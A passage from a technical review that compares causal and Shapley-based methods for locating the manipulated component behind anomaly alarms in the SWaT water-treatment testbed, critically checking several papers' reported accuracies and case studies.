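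Michiels and colleagues tested the method on random causal graphs with 100 to 1,000 variables. For each variable, they calculated how much the model's output would change if an intervention moved the variable from its baseline to its actual value. These effects need not add up to a particular total, so they compared only the rankings. For variables without causes, Causal Integrated Gradients matched the true ranking almost perfectly and causal Shapley values came close. Conditional SHAP and ordinary Integrated Gradients did much worse.

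The new method took minutes, while causal Shapley values took hours. The comparison also concerned accuracy with limited computation, since the causal Shapley values came from only ten sampled orders, and from four in graphs with 464 or more variables. A SWaT detector with 2,550 inputs has more variables than any of these graphs, but Michiels and colleagues also ran the method on data with 6,941 genes.

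This benchmark tests the method against each variable's known effect on the model's output. Nobody disturbed a variable, so it doesn't show whether the method finds the root cause of an anomaly. A second test comes closer, using a simulation of gene activity driven by a known set of regulator genes. The best version of the method scored about 98, where a random ranking scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100.

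Michiels and colleagues then damaged the part of the graph that contains these regulators:

| Share of arrows affected | Removed | Reversed | False arrows added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 93.3 | 78.6 | 96.4 |
| 50% | 89.5 | 61.8 | 95.4 |
| 75% | 70.4 | 50.7 | 93.9 |

Extra arrows in the causal graph do almost no harm, as Yokoyama and colleagues also found for Shapley values over noise terms. An analyst who is unsure whether an arrow exists should therefore probably include it. Uncertainty about an arrow's direction is more serious, because reversed arrows, which Yokoyama and colleagues did not test, do by far the most damage.

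The test on real immune cells had no true graph to use, so it relied on approximate ones. The method also can't handle loops, so Michiels and colleagues removed them by deleting 399 of 12,136 arrows, a small loss in their data. In a water plant, deleting arrows this way would cut the control loops that spread false readings.

### When the graph makes the ranking worse

The two-meter example favors these methods, because the detector scores each meter separately and the graph supplies the missing connection. The chain of three sensors, in which X1 drives X2 and X2 drives X3, is a harder case because its detector already checks each sensor against the others. The right answer is X2 whether the attacker falsifies its reading, so that the sensors show 0, 4 and 0, or changes the real quantity there, so that they show 0, 4 and 4.

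| | X1 | X2 | X3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False reading at X2** | | | |
| Marginal SHAP | −0.5 | 35.5 | −1 |
| Causal Shapley | −1.0 | 20.9 | 14.0 |
| Asymmetric Shapley | −0.25 | 7.5 | 26.75 |
| Causal Integrated Gradients | 0 | 12 | 24 |
| **Physical change at X2** | | | |
| Marginal SHAP | −0.5 | 11.5 | −5 |
| Causal Shapley | −1.0 | −3.1 | 10.0 |
| Asymmetric Shapley | −0.25 | 7.5 | −1.25 |
| Causal Integrated Gradients | 0 | 8 | 0 |

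Marginal SHAP, which uses no graph, is right both times, and each of the causal methods is wrong once. Asymmetric values and Causal Integrated Gradients attribute the false reading to X3. They treat the value of 4 at X2 as real, so X3 appears to have failed to follow it, as it did in the noise terms.

Causal Shapley values fail on the physical change for a different reason. In half of the orders, the method sets X3 to 4 before it sets X2. The detector then receives a high value at X3 with nothing upstream to explain it, and the score jumps. The method attributes that jump to X3 and gives X2 a negative contribution for removing it.

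However, a graph can correct the error ordinary Integrated Gradients made when X1 happened to be at −2 while the attacker forced X2 to 2. The ordinary method attributed 8 to X1 and 7 to X2. The causal version attributes 1 to X1 and 12 to X2, because it takes into account that X2 is far above what X1 would normally produce. So whether a graph helps depends on the detector and the type of attack, and an operator may not know the type until someone has found the cause.

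### An energy score without arrows

*From Graphs to Gradients* (Evangelatos et al., July 2026) tries to do without causal directions. It models the plant with an energy function that is low for normal combinations of readings and high for unusual ones. The energy is the sum of one term for each variable and one for each connected pair, and the connections have no direction. A variable's basic score is the size of the energy's slope with respect to that variable. For an on/off actuator, it is the difference in energy between on and off. Other scores average over many possible plant states or measure how sharply the energy curves.

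For the two meters, the normal data give the energy x²/2 + (y − x)²/2. At the alarm readings, the slope is 1 for each meter, so the meters tie. The energy is the same in the plant where Y drives X, so they tie there too. This is consistent with the paper's description of the scores as measures of sensitivity, not direct estimates of causal effects.

Its SWaT case is a tank overflow. An attacker holds the level reading low, so the controller keeps the inflow pump running and the outlet valve closed. Evangelatos and colleagues report that the explanation matches this sequence when read with knowledge of the control logic, but they publish no scores for the three variables. Stage 1 of the actual SWaT testbed has a valve at the inlet and a pump at the outlet, so the case seems to be a simplified illustration.

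The paper tests the method against SWaT's attack labels. As more of the plant's variables were included, the share of top-ranked variables that were correct rose to 100%, while GNNExplainer, a tool for explaining neural networks on graphs, stayed near zero. GNNExplainer is the only competitor tested, so the result is hard to compare with SHAP, Integrated Gradients or raw-error ranking. The labels may also be too broad, because the paper describes them as recording which components were "affected" in each attack, which could include components that only reacted. On a measure that covers the whole ranking, the method got worse as the number of variables grew, though it stayed ahead of GNNExplainer.

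### Separating the detector from the plant

A weakness of all the methods that divide the detector's score is that a variable can get a large share either because it strongly affects the plant or because the detector gives it a large weight. Suppose an engineer had not divided y² by Y's variance, so that the two-meter detector's score was x² + y². With the same attack, readings and graph as before, the causal Shapley values are now 4.5 for X and 5.5 for Y. Asymmetric values still rank X first, 6 to 4, but they would also rank Y first if Y's weight were more than six times the original.

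Heskes and colleagues mix the two on purpose. They argue that an explanation limited to the detector's inputs ignores root causes that act mainly through other variables, and that people expect an explanation to include them. They also split each variable's score into direct and indirect effects, which partly answers the objection by showing how much of the score comes from effects that pass through the plant. Bucur (2025), a co-author of the method, says in a later talk that interventions are the best choice for explaining the process that generates the data. Michiels and colleagues likewise describe their method as "true to the data rather than to the model" and advise against using it to debug a model.

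Rozenfeld also supports adding causal information. He argues that a method without it still makes causal assumptions, either leaving out links between variables or adding ones that don't exist.

The defence is convincing for a model of bike rentals, because the model predicts a real quantity that the season and the weather influence. It is weaker for an anomaly score, which measures how unusual the readings are by one particular detector's standard and does not correspond to anything in the plant. Explaining the process that generates the data would mean choosing a real target, as do-Shapley does, but the plant's log has no variable for which component someone tampered with.

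Building the causal graph into the detector doesn't guarantee that an explanation finds the cause of an anomaly either. *Causally-Constrained Probabilistic Forecasting for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) does this, then ranks sensors partly by replacing each one's recent readings with its normal median and measuring how far the anomaly score falls. The paper warns that these rankings describe how the detector responds to changed inputs and may not match the effects of physical interventions.

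## Building a causal model of a plant

Methods that recover noise terms or divide an anomaly score along causal arrows need a causal graph of the plant. An analyst can estimate the graph from recorded readings (causal discovery) or draw it from engineering documents. An analyst can also skip the graph and rerun the incident in a simulator.

Homaei, Tarif and colleagues (2025) combine causal discovery with a few engineering rules to build a digital twin, a computer model that follows the state of a real plant. Their twin, described in *Causal Digital Twins for Cyber-Physical Security in Water Systems*, is a structural causal model fitted to normal data. They report that it finds the root cause far more often than SHAP, LIME or Integrated Gradients. However, their formulas, results and case studies are not all consistent with one another.

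### From readings to arrows

For each of SWaT's 51 variables, Homaei and colleagues look for direct causes among the values of all variables over the previous five seconds. They cut the list to at most ten candidates per variable using time-delayed mutual information, which measures how much one variable's earlier value reduces the uncertainty about another's present value. This step can't separate causes from correlates, because two valves with a common cause also carry information about each other.

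The PC algorithm, a standard method of causal discovery, starts with a link between every pair of variables and deletes a link if its two variables are independent given some of the others. In the three-sensor chain, where X1 drives X2 and X2 drives X3, the readings of X1 and X3 are correlated. But once X2 is known, X1 provides no further information about X3, so the algorithm deletes their link.

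Independence tests often can't determine the direction of the remaining links. The tests would give the same results if X3 drove X2 and X2 drove X1. Homaei and colleagues therefore add rules: causes come before effects, flow sensors affect level sensors, and controller outputs affect actuators. The two flow meters have a single link and no third variable to test against, so the link's direction depends entirely on such rules. Time order shows the direction if a change at X reaches Y at least a second later. If both meters react within the same second, the analyst has to know the pipework.

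For SWaT, the procedure took 23 minutes and produced a graph with 127 arrows.

### Scores for violated mechanisms

The next step is to fit an equation to each variable. For a continuous variable, the equation adds a constant, a weighted term for each cause, a term for the squares of the causes, and noise. For an on/off actuator, a similar sum gives the probability that it is on.

These equations contain no products of variables, which a model of a plant often needs. Water flows from stage 1 to the tank in stage 3 only if pump P101 is running and valve MV201 is open. If both are coded as 0 or 1, a weighted sum of the two that gives no flow when only the pump is running, and none when only the valve is open, also gives no flow when the pump is running and the valve is open.

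The model then scores each variable by how many standard deviations its reading is from the value its equation predicts. This score is the size of the noise term, and it ranks the root cause first in both versions of the two-meter example. To raise alarms, Homaei and colleagues sum these scores into an index, giving more weight to variables with more causes and effects.

To find the root cause, they also calculate a "causal effect" and a Shapley value. The causal effect is the average index when a variable is forced to its abnormal value, minus the average when it is forced to a normal value. The paper doesn't explain how the final ranking combines the two quantities. It also reports an attribution time of 12.7 milliseconds without explaining how it avoids calculating 2⁵¹ subsets.

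Applied to the two meters, the formulas give:

| Quantity | X, if X drives Y | Y, if X drives Y | X, if Y drives X | Y, if Y drives X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation score | 2 | 1 | 0.71 | 2.12 |
| Causal effect on the index | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Shapley value | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.07 |

The paper doesn't specify what counts as a variable's normal value or which index value to divide up, so the last two rows use each variable's average and the average index. With these choices, the violation scores are right in both plants, the causal effect picks Y in both, and the Shapley value is wrong in both. The later steps go wrong because they force the downstream meter to its alarm value while the upstream flow stays normal. This breaks the relation between the meters, which no attacker did, and raises the index.

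### The reported accuracy

Homaei and colleagues give these top-k accuracies for all three of their datasets, which are SWaT, WADI and HAI, a testbed with 78 variables:

| Method | Top 1 | Top 3 | Top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal Digital Twin | 78.4% | 91.3% | 96.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 48.7% | 71.2% | 81.6% |
| SHAP | 45.2% | 68.7% | 79.4% |
| LIME | 41.8% | 65.3% | 76.2% |

A lead of almost 30 percentage points would matter a lot to an operator. But the paper doesn't state which detector the three attribution methods explained, which baseline they used, or what counts as a hit when an attack changes several components. It also doesn't test raw-error ranking, which beat SHAP at the moment of the alarm in Fung and colleagues' 2024 comparison. Its SHAP figure differs from other results on SWaT.

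Stealthy attacks, in which a reading drifts slowly, gave the lowest accuracy, 68.1%. *DAICS* (2020), which presents a neural-network detector, describes one such attack that lowered a level reading by 0.5 mm a second for seven minutes. The total error is 210 mm, but a model that uses only five seconds of data covers at most 2.5 mm of that drift. Homaei and colleagues tried windows of 10 and 20 seconds, but the model overfitted.

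The 68.1% figure is a "causal attribution accuracy", which may differ from top-1 accuracy. Identifying four of the six stealthy attacks correctly would give 66.7%. The figures for the five attack categories, weighted by the number of attacks, average 82.6%, not 78.4%.

An ablation study, which removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, gives these attribution accuracies on SWaT:

- statistics only: 45.2%
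- structural equations only: 58.9%
- causal graph only: 62.7%
- interventions only: 74.6%
- complete method: 78.4%

This suggests that calculating interventions helps most. However, the structural equations need a graph to determine which causes to include, and interventions need both the graph and the equations. The paper doesn't explain how any of the three works alone. The result for the complete method, including its margin of error, is also identical to the one for all three datasets combined.

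Two robustness results are also hard to explain. With up to 40% of the sensors missing, attribution accuracy stays at 54% or more. If 40% of the sensors are missing at random, the manipulated one is absent about 40% of the time, so the model would have to be right in 90% of the remaining cases, which is better than with all sensors present. A model moved from SWaT to HAI reaches 74.7% after nine minutes of adaptation, although a graph of one plant contains no arrows for the variables of another.

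### Checking the inferred graph

Nobody has a complete true graph of SWaT, so Homaei and colleagues test their discovery method on synthetic data. Their SWaT-like system has 51 variables and 45 true arrows, and the method finds 42 arrows with few errors. The graph it infers for the real plant has almost three times as many arrows. A graph with 51 variables and only 45 arrows also has at least six unconnected pieces, but water and control signals link the stages of SWaT. The method's success on the synthetic graph is therefore weak evidence that its graph of the real plant is accurate.

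They also report that 90.8% of the inferred arrows satisfy physical constraints and 89.1% follow time order (87.3% in another part of the paper). But the method uses physical rules and time order to build the graph, so the high compliance is partly a result of its design. An arrow can also satisfy every rule and still be false. For example, an arrow from any tank to any pump would satisfy a rule that levels determine pump activation, even if that tank's level had no effect on that pump.

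In a third check, the model predicts the effects of 23 "observed operational interventions" in the recordings with an accuracy of 91.7% to 96.1%. The paper doesn't list these interventions. If they are ordinary switching operations, the controller triggered them in response to the readings, so they aren't interventions in the causal sense.

Other researchers can't easily settle these questions. The paper says in one place that the full code is available, but its closing statement says the data and code are not public and the corresponding author may share them on request.

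### Attacks 1 and 15 in the testbed's list

The paper describes two attacks in detail, but neither description matches the published attack list. It presents SWaT attack 1 as a manipulation of the level sensor LIT101. Homaei and colleagues report that the causal model correctly identifies LIT101 as the cause, while SHAP wrongly identifies the flow meter FIT101.

Koutroulis, Mutlu and Kern (2022), in *A Causality-Inspired Approach for Anomaly Detection in a Water Treatment Testbed*, list 32 attacks using the testbed's own attack numbers. In their list, attack 1 opens the inlet valve MV101. *DAICS* also describes the first attack as switching a motorised valve from closed to open for 15 minutes to make a tank overflow.

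If this is the attack that Homaei and colleagues analysed, the root cause was MV101 and both methods were wrong. The causal model gave MV101 an effect of 0.34 and ranked it below LIT101, which had an effect of 0.89. SHAP also pointed to FIT101 in the ShaTS test of an attack on MV101, so it is plausible that the case study was mislabelled.

Attack 15 is the paper's example of a complex attack. It supposedly coordinates actions in stages 2 to 5, and the model traces it through P201, AIT201, FIT201, P501 and DPIT301. But attack 15 is not among the 32 attacks that Koutroulis and colleagues detected or the four they missed, so it must be one of the five that had no effect on the plant's physical state. In that case, there would have been no physical cascade to trace.

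The chain itself is also doubtful. P201, a salt-dosing pump, appears in none of the 32 descriptions. AIT201 measures salt and FIT201 measures flow, and Goh and colleagues state that FIT201 controls the dosing pumps. The flow should therefore influence the salt level, but the chain has the salt level influencing the flow.

Researchers don't all number the attacks alike, which might explain the mismatch, but neither case matches under the numbering that Fung and colleagues seem to use either. They give the number 10 to the attack that set AIT504 to 16, which is attack 19 in the testbed's list. Their number fits if the 32 detected attacks are counted from zero. Counted that way, attack 1 turns on the backup pump P102 and attack 15 turns off two dosing pumps in stage 2.

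Top-1 accuracy is only meaningful if the researchers compare each ranking with the component the attacker actually changed. Both published examples raise doubts about whether they did, although these errors don't prove that the overall accuracy of 78.4% is wrong.

### Models drawn from engineering knowledge

Koutroulis and colleagues choose a few causes and effects by hand because they consider causal discovery computationally demanding for large non-linear datasets. One neural network predicts the level LIT101 from its own past and the states of pumps P101 and P102. Another predicts LIT301 from its own past and two chemical dosing pumps. The other networks each predict one sensor from its own past.

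The method turns prediction errors into alarms by treating a possible attack as the treatment and the error as its outcome. A linear regression compares recent errors with those from normal operation at similar readings, and a statistical test then identifies outliers. The method therefore estimates the effect of an attack on the prediction error, not the effect of one component on another. It detected 32 of 36 attacks with no false alarms. Applying the outlier test directly to the errors of the sensor AIT502 gave a false-positive rate of 10.8%.

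The sensors whose models contributed to an alarm also serve as root-cause candidates. Koutroulis and colleagues don't report top-k accuracy, but their list allows a rough count:

| What the attacker changed | Attacks detected | Attacks with a manipulated component among the candidates |
|---|---|---|
| sensors only | 17 | 17 |
| sensors and actuators | 8 | 7 |
| actuators only | 7 | 0 |

The last result follows from the design, since the models predict only sensor readings and can never identify a valve or pump as the cause. When an attacker interfered with valve MV303 in stage 3, the only candidate was LIT401, a level sensor in stage 4.

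Hand-drawn arrows can be wrong too. Dosing pumps add chemicals and probably have little effect on the level of a large tank. But the flow meter FIT201 controls them, so they tend to run when water is flowing towards that tank. The second model therefore seems to rely on a correlation that arises because the flow affects both the pumps and the tank level, rather than on a cause.

A coarser graph is easier to get right. In *Data-Driven Diagnosis for Large Cyber-Physical-Systems with Minimal Prior Information*, Steude, Diedrich and colleagues (2025) ask engineers only which subsystems can pass a fault to which others. A neural network marks each subsystem as normal or abnormal. An algorithm then scores every subsystem that could have caused the abnormal ones. The score depends on how many abnormal subsystems it can reach, how close they are, whether it is abnormal itself, and how long a chain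 of abnormal subsystems follows from it.

This graph may contain loops. Every subsystem in a loop can reach every other, so the other three criteria must distinguish them. In simulations, the resulting set contained the true cause in 82% of cases and narrowed the search in 73%. The operator still has to find the faulty component within the subsystem.

Malarkkan and colleagues make a broader case for causal models and propose treating an anomaly as a change in the graph itself, such as an arrow that disappears or weakens. If an attacker holds the inlet valve open, for example, the valve no longer responds to the tank level, so the arrow from LIT101 to MV101 disappears. Detecting that change would reveal a broken mechanism as well as an unusual reading.

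Malarkkan and colleagues tested only how well the methods detect anomalies. They compare F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies detected. On SWaT, three causal methods scored 0.75 to 0.82 and three deep-learning methods scored 0.55 to 0.79. On WADI, the causal methods scored 0.35 to 0.79 and the deep-learning methods 0.13 to 0.25. They leave tests of root-cause localisation to future work, and a high F1 score doesn't show that a method can locate the root cause.

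### Loops, hidden modes and repetitive data

Causal discovery is difficult in industrial plants partly because they depend on feedback, while the PC algorithm assumes a causal graph without loops. Treating each variable's value at each second as a separate node removes a loop only if every effect takes at least one second. If a controller reads a sensor and moves a valve within the same second, the loop remains within that time step.

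Good control also hides causal links. Suppose a controller adjusts a tank's inlet so precisely that the level stays constant whatever the demand. The inflow then varies while the level doesn't, so the two are uncorrelated. The PC algorithm deletes the link between them because it relies on the assumption that causes and their effects are statistically dependent.

By contrast, hidden operating modes create false links, for example between flow and pressure. Homaei and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend that experts check the graph. Koutroulis and colleagues also assume that there are no hidden common causes.

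SWaT's normal data contained a clear case of a mode that no logged variable records. iTrust explains that the first version of the recording began while the plant was emptying its tank. For 30 minutes, the level reading changed although the log recorded no water flowing in or out. A later version leaves out this period. Goh and colleagues add that the plant started with empty tanks and took about five hours to stabilise, which is another such mode.

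Components that always switch together cause a different problem. If three valves always have the same position, any two are independent given the third. The PC algorithm therefore deletes two of the three links between them, and the order of the tests determines which link remains.

Normal data also contain few interventions. The recording rarely shows an inlet opening above a full tank, and backup pumps such as P102 may not run at all. A model has to extrapolate to these situations, which attackers create on purpose. Malarkkan and colleagues suggest adding a few deliberate interventions, such as overriding an actuator. One would be enough to show which of the two flow meters drives the other. If an engineer reduces the flow at X and the flow at Y also falls, X drives Y.

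Recording for longer is a poor substitute. Five days at one record a second give 432,000 records, but neighbouring records are nearly identical. If a test treats them as independent, even a correlation of 0.003 is significant at the 5% level, so the graph can end up with many meaningless links. Homaei and colleagues use this significance level and don't mention a correction.

### When an attack changes the mechanisms

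A structural causal model can find an attack because the attack breaks one of the model's equations. But an attack can also push the plant into a state where other equations fail, even though nobody tampered with the components they describe.

This happens in the attack that Adepu and Mathur describe, in which the level reading LIT101 stays at 790 mm while pump P101 empties the tank. A model trained on normal data learns that water flows past FIT201 whenever the pump runs. Once the tank is empty, the pump still runs but the flow is zero, so the equation for FIT201 has a large error. The manipulated sensor, LIT101, stays close to its predicted value in any one second, so the violation scores would rank FIT201 first.

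Goh and colleagues describe a similar attack on the tank in stage 3. The attacker raised the reading of LIT301 to 1,100 mm for seven minutes, so the controller turned on a pump to remove the supposed surplus. The log shows a high level and a running pump, which looks like correct control, but the actual level had fallen below the low mark while the pump was still running.

The rule that flow sensors affect level sensors also treats readings as if they were the quantities they measure. If an attacker sets the reading of FIT101 to zero while the inlet is open, a model with an arrow from FIT101 to LIT101 predicts that the level will stop rising. The actual level keeps rising, so LIT101 looks suspicious too.

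An analyst can reduce this problem by including the true level as a separate variable and estimating it from the flows. The inflow minus the outflow over several minutes gives the expected change in level, and a frozen or drifting level reading won't match it. The estimate fails if the attacker also falsifies the flow meters.

A plant's structure can also change without an attack. Homaei and colleagues assume this structure is stable but note that frequent equipment changes would violate the assumption. When they simulated seasonal changes and ageing equipment, the F1 score fell by between 4.1% and 18.7% before the model adapted.

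### Rerunning a failure in a simulator

Researchers can use simulators to study causes without estimating a causal graph from data. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) starts from a single failure and looks for the parts of the situation that caused it. This is a question of actual causality, whereas general causality concerns what usually follows from what.

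In one example, a simulated car crashes on a track with obstacles. The method removes some obstacles, reruns the simulation and checks whether the same crash occurs. The explanation is the smallest set of obstacles that reproduces the crash. Obstacles the car never observed cannot be part of the explanation. A crash into a different obstacle counts as a different failure, because removing one obstacle may send the car into another.

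The number of possible sets doubles with each added obstacle. To search faster, the method removes obstacles at random to estimate each one's responsibility, then tries those with the highest responsibility first. An obstacle's responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest set that contains it and whose removal prevents the failure.

Elimelech and colleagues tested this on 32 crashes. With 15 obstacles, an exhaustive search took a median of 1,152 simulation runs, while the guided search took 399 and found equally small explanations, with a median of three obstacles. With six obstacles, the exhaustive search needed fewer runs than the guided search, 64 against 237.

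In *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026) move the obstacles instead of only removing them. An obstacle has more responsibility if shifting it slightly would prevent the crash. In one crash, removing any one of five obstacles would have prevented it, so the earlier measure gave all five a responsibility of 1. The new measure gave them values between 0.36 and 0.90, and the top three were exactly the obstacles that reproduced the crash. In two driving simulators, the new ranking consistently led to an explanation in fewer runs.

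Neither paper tests a plant, but their definitions apply to one. In SWaT attack 35, the attacker turned off pump P101 and kept its backup, P102, off. Turning off P101 alone might only start the backup, so the smallest set that reproduces the failure would contain both pumps. Restoring either one would get the water moving again, so each has a responsibility of 1. If the attacker had also closed the valve behind the pumps, restoring any one component would not get the water moving, and a test that resets one variable at a time would find no cause.

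In the driving tests, the researchers know every obstacle on the track and can remove it, but a plant operator doesn't know what the attacker did. Finding the cause therefore requires adding possible manipulations to a normal simulation and comparing the results with the recorded readings. SWaT has 51 variables, so there are 51 single components and 1,275 pairs to try. Each needs several runs, because the attacker could have chosen many false values and starting times.

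Such a search could find the cause in the example of the two flow meters. In a simulator of the plant where X drives Y, forcing the flow at X to 2 with an ordinary side stream of 1 reproduces both readings. Forcing the flow at Y to 3 leaves X near its average of 0, which doesn't match the recorded 2. In the plant where Y drives X, only forcing Y reproduces both readings without an unusual noise term. The search can distinguish the two cases because the simulator's builders programmed the direction of the flow.

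A simulator is therefore a causal model, and errors in it can lead an analyst to identify the wrong component as the cause. Elimelech and colleagues also assume that the car's surroundings fully determine a run. A real plant has noise, so an analyst would have to decide how closely a simulated run must match the plant's record. The Tennessee Eastman simulator, which models a chemical plant, would allow a first test of the method.

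## Why tests on the same attacks disagree

Published results differ widely on how often SHAP finds the component an attacker manipulated. When Mishra and colleagues tested it on SWaT, the component was among SHAP's top three in 5.5% of cases, about as often as in a random ordering. Homaei and colleagues, who built the Causal Digital Twin, report 68.7% for SHAP on SWaT and two other datasets. The details of the tests rule out some explanations for this gap but not others.

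### Replacing one sensor's readings

Mishra and colleagues tested SHAP as a rival to their own method, conditional attribution. It replaces each sensor's series in the alarm window W with its series from the three most similar normal windows, and averages the fall in the anomaly score f:

φⱼ = average of [ f(W) − f(W with sensor j's series replaced) ]

The method finds similar windows by comparing compressed versions of them. One variant uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), a neural network that reduces each window to eight numbers. The other uses UMAP, which places similar windows close together in ten dimensions.

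For the two flow meters, with single readings and unlimited normal data, replacing X with values that are normal when Y is 3 lowers the average score from 8.5 to 7.25, so X gets 1.25. Replacing Y with values that are normal when X is 2 lowers it to 6.5, so Y gets 2. These attributions don't add up to the score because, unlike SHAP, the method changes only one sensor at a time. They are the same in both plants, so the method ranks the root cause first only in the plant where Y drives X.

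The limit that Mishra and colleagues prove on the gap between this method and a marginal version, which draws the replacements from all normal windows, is:

|φⱼ(conditional) − φⱼ(marginal)| ≤ L × W₁

L is the fastest the score can change as sensor j's series changes. W₁ is the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of the sensor's usual behaviour and its normal behaviour in the present situation. It is the average distance one must move the first distribution to turn it into the second. A squared error has a finite L only if the readings stay within a fixed range.

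Mishra and colleagues call this difference the bias of the marginal version, but the proof only bounds how large the difference can be. It doesn't show which version is more likely to find the root cause.

### A chance-level score for SHAP

Mishra and colleagues compare their method with KernelSHAP, ShaTS and three methods that reason causally, AERCA, RCD and CIRCA. The top-k scores on SWaT are:

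| Method | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional attribution, VAE | 53.7% | 60.1% | 69.4% |
| Conditional attribution, UMAP | 48.1% | 52.3% | 63.8% |
| ShaTS | 39.3% | 51.3% | 60.1% |
| AERCA | 29.0% | 33.0% | 45.5% |
| RCD | 0% | 0% | 30.0% |
| CIRCA | 0% | 0% | 30.0% |
| KernelSHAP | 5.5% | 6.4% | 13.8% |
| Random ordering | 5.9% | 9.8% | 19.6% |

KernelSHAP did no better than chance, and a method without a causal graph beat three causal ones.

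KernelSHAP scored near chance on SWaT with each of five kinds of neural network as the detector, with top-3 scores from 4.1% to 9.7%. It was also near chance on MSDS, a cloud-computing dataset with ten variables, where it scored 31.1% and random ordering would score 30%. But SHAP did clearly better than chance in Fung and colleagues' 2024 study, which also used detectors trained on normal data. That suggests the low scores are partly due to how Mishra and colleagues set up KernelSHAP, and not only to SHAP itself.

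### What grouping over time contributes

ShaTS can treat each component's whole window as one player. It can also group readings by second, to show when an attack starts or ends, or by stage of the plant. When Franco de la Peña and colleagues grouped SWaT's readings by stage, ShaTS identified the attacked stage in 19 of the 21 detected attacks. KernelSHAP identified it in 8 when they calculated its values first and then added them up by stage.

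In the table above, ShaTS has a top-3 score 33.8 percentage points higher than KernelSHAP, and conditional attribution scores another 14.4 points higher. Both replace a component's whole series at once, so most of the gain over KernelSHAP probably comes from grouping, not from choosing similar normal windows. The last 14.4 points combine the effects of using similar windows and dropping the Shapley average. Mishra and colleagues compare similar windows with randomly chosen ones, but publish only heat maps, not top-k scores.

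A small example shows why grouping could matter. Suppose a sensor reads a = 4 and b = 4 in two successive seconds, the baseline is 0, and the detector penalises both high readings and sudden jumps:

score = (a + b)²/4 + 5 × (a − b)²

The score is 16 when both readings are kept, 0 when both are replaced, and 84 when only one is kept, because the sensor then seems to jump. The exact Shapley value of each reading is 8, the average of a rise of 84 and a fall of 68. An estimate from too few subsets can give the rise and the fall unequal weight. If the two readings are treated as one group, the score only changes from 0 to 16.

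KernelSHAP estimates each input's contribution from a sample of input subsets. Franco de la Peña and colleagues used the software's default of 3,428 subsets for 690 inputs, or about five per input. Mishra and colleagues don't report how many subsets they used, but their SWaT windows have 2,550 inputs, for which the default formula would give fewer than three per input. Sampling error may not fully explain KernelSHAP's near-chance result on SWaT, because it was also near chance on MSDS, which has only 500 inputs per window.

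### The causal methods took a different test

Han, Absar and colleagues (2025), in *Root Cause Analysis of Anomalies in Multivariate Time Series*, introduced AERCA. It relies on Granger causality, which holds between two series if the past of one helps to predict the other. AERCA models each variable as a function of all variables' past values plus a noise term:

xⱼ(t) = fⱼ(past values of all variables) + uⱼ(t)

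AERCA uses one neural network to recover the noise terms from the readings, and a second to reconstruct the readings from the noise terms and earlier readings. Training uses normal data and pushes the noise terms to be independent of one another. During an anomaly, AERCA ranks variables by how many standard deviations their noise terms are from normal.

AERCA assumes that there are no hidden common causes and that no cause takes effect within the same time step. On four simulated systems, it ranked a true root cause first at least 99.6% of the time. On SWaT it did so only 22.0% of the time, and Han and colleagues suggest this is because the plant violates these assumptions.

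They probably made this worse by keeping only one SWaT reading in ten, because any effect that takes less than ten seconds can then fall within a single step. Suppose the two flow meters react within one step and their past readings don't help predict their current ones. AERCA then predicts 0 for both and treats X's reading of 2 and Y's reading of 3 as noise terms. X's is 2 standard deviations from normal and Y's is 2.12, so AERCA identifies Y as the root cause even when it is X.

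Of the other two methods, RCD learns only the part of the causal graph around the root cause, while CIRCA takes its graph from domain knowledge. Han and colleagues don't describe the graph CIRCA used for SWaT. RCD and CIRCA have identical averages and standard deviations on every SWaT measure. Two different algorithms are unlikely to produce the same rankings by chance, so both may have failed and returned the variables in some default order.

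Mishra and colleagues' scores for all three causal methods in their comparison match those Han and colleagues had published, to three decimals and on both datasets. Mishra and colleagues probably copied the scores rather than rerunning the methods. If so, the scores come from a different test. Han and colleagues used 20 sequences of readings, while Mishra and colleagues list results for 36 attacks. The scoring formulas differ too. If an attack manipulates five variables and a method lists three, all correct, it scores 100% under Han and colleagues' formula and 60% under Mishra and colleagues'.

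Even the chance level in the AERCA test is uncertain. Han and colleagues report an average of 13.35 root-cause variables per SWaT sequence. If that is right, a random ordering would score about 26% for the top 3, barely below AERCA's 29.0%. But RCD's top-10 scores average 0.300 with a standard deviation of 0.458, which is exactly what six perfect scores and fourteen zeros would give. With 13 root causes, a perfect score would require all ten top-ranked variables to be correct, which is very unlikely for a method that found nothing in the other sequences. The sequences may therefore contain far fewer root causes than reported, which would make the chance level much lower.

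For these reasons, the comparison is weak evidence against causal reasoning. It shows that conditional attribution can do fairly well without a causal graph, but it doesn't show that conditional attribution would beat a causal method on the same attacks.

### From 5.5% to 68.7%

Franco de la Peña and colleagues provide a useful third result, because they publish the top three components for every detected attack. Dividing the credit equally when an attack changed several variables, as Mishra and colleagues do, gives KernelSHAP a top-3 score of 32.5% and ShaTS 57.9%. The three tests of SHAP compare as follows:

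| | Mishra and colleagues | Franco de la Peña and colleagues | Homaei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP's top-3 score | 5.5% | 32.5% (calculated from their results) | 68.7% |
| Data | SWaT | SWaT | SWaT, WADI and HAI |
| Detector | VAE trained on normal data | classifier trained on labelled attacks | not stated |
| Reference readings for SHAP | not stated | 500 windows, 12.1% of them anomalous | not stated |
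| Inputs | 50 steps × 51 variables | 10 steps × 69 columns | not stated |
| Attacks scored | 36 | 21 detected attacks | not stated |
| Several manipulated variables | equal shares | no rule stated | not stated |

**Datasets.** Pooling SWaT with two other plants can't explain the gap between the first and last columns. Homaei and colleagues count 41 attacks in SWaT, 15 in WADI and 28 in HAI. Even if SHAP had scored 5.5% on SWaT and 100% on the other two, its average over all attacks would be only 54%. Weighting the datasets equally would raise it to 68.5%, still just below the reported figure.

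Changing the detector made little difference in Mishra and colleagues' test, but all five of their detectors learned only from normal data. Franco de la Peña and colleagues split each stretch of 1,000 readings into 80% for training and validation and 20% for testing, so their classifier could learn from one part of an attack and be tested on another part of the same attack. If a model has already learned which reading marks an attack, SHAP can probably point to that reading more easily. Nobody can check whether this also helped Homaei and colleagues, because their detector is unknown.

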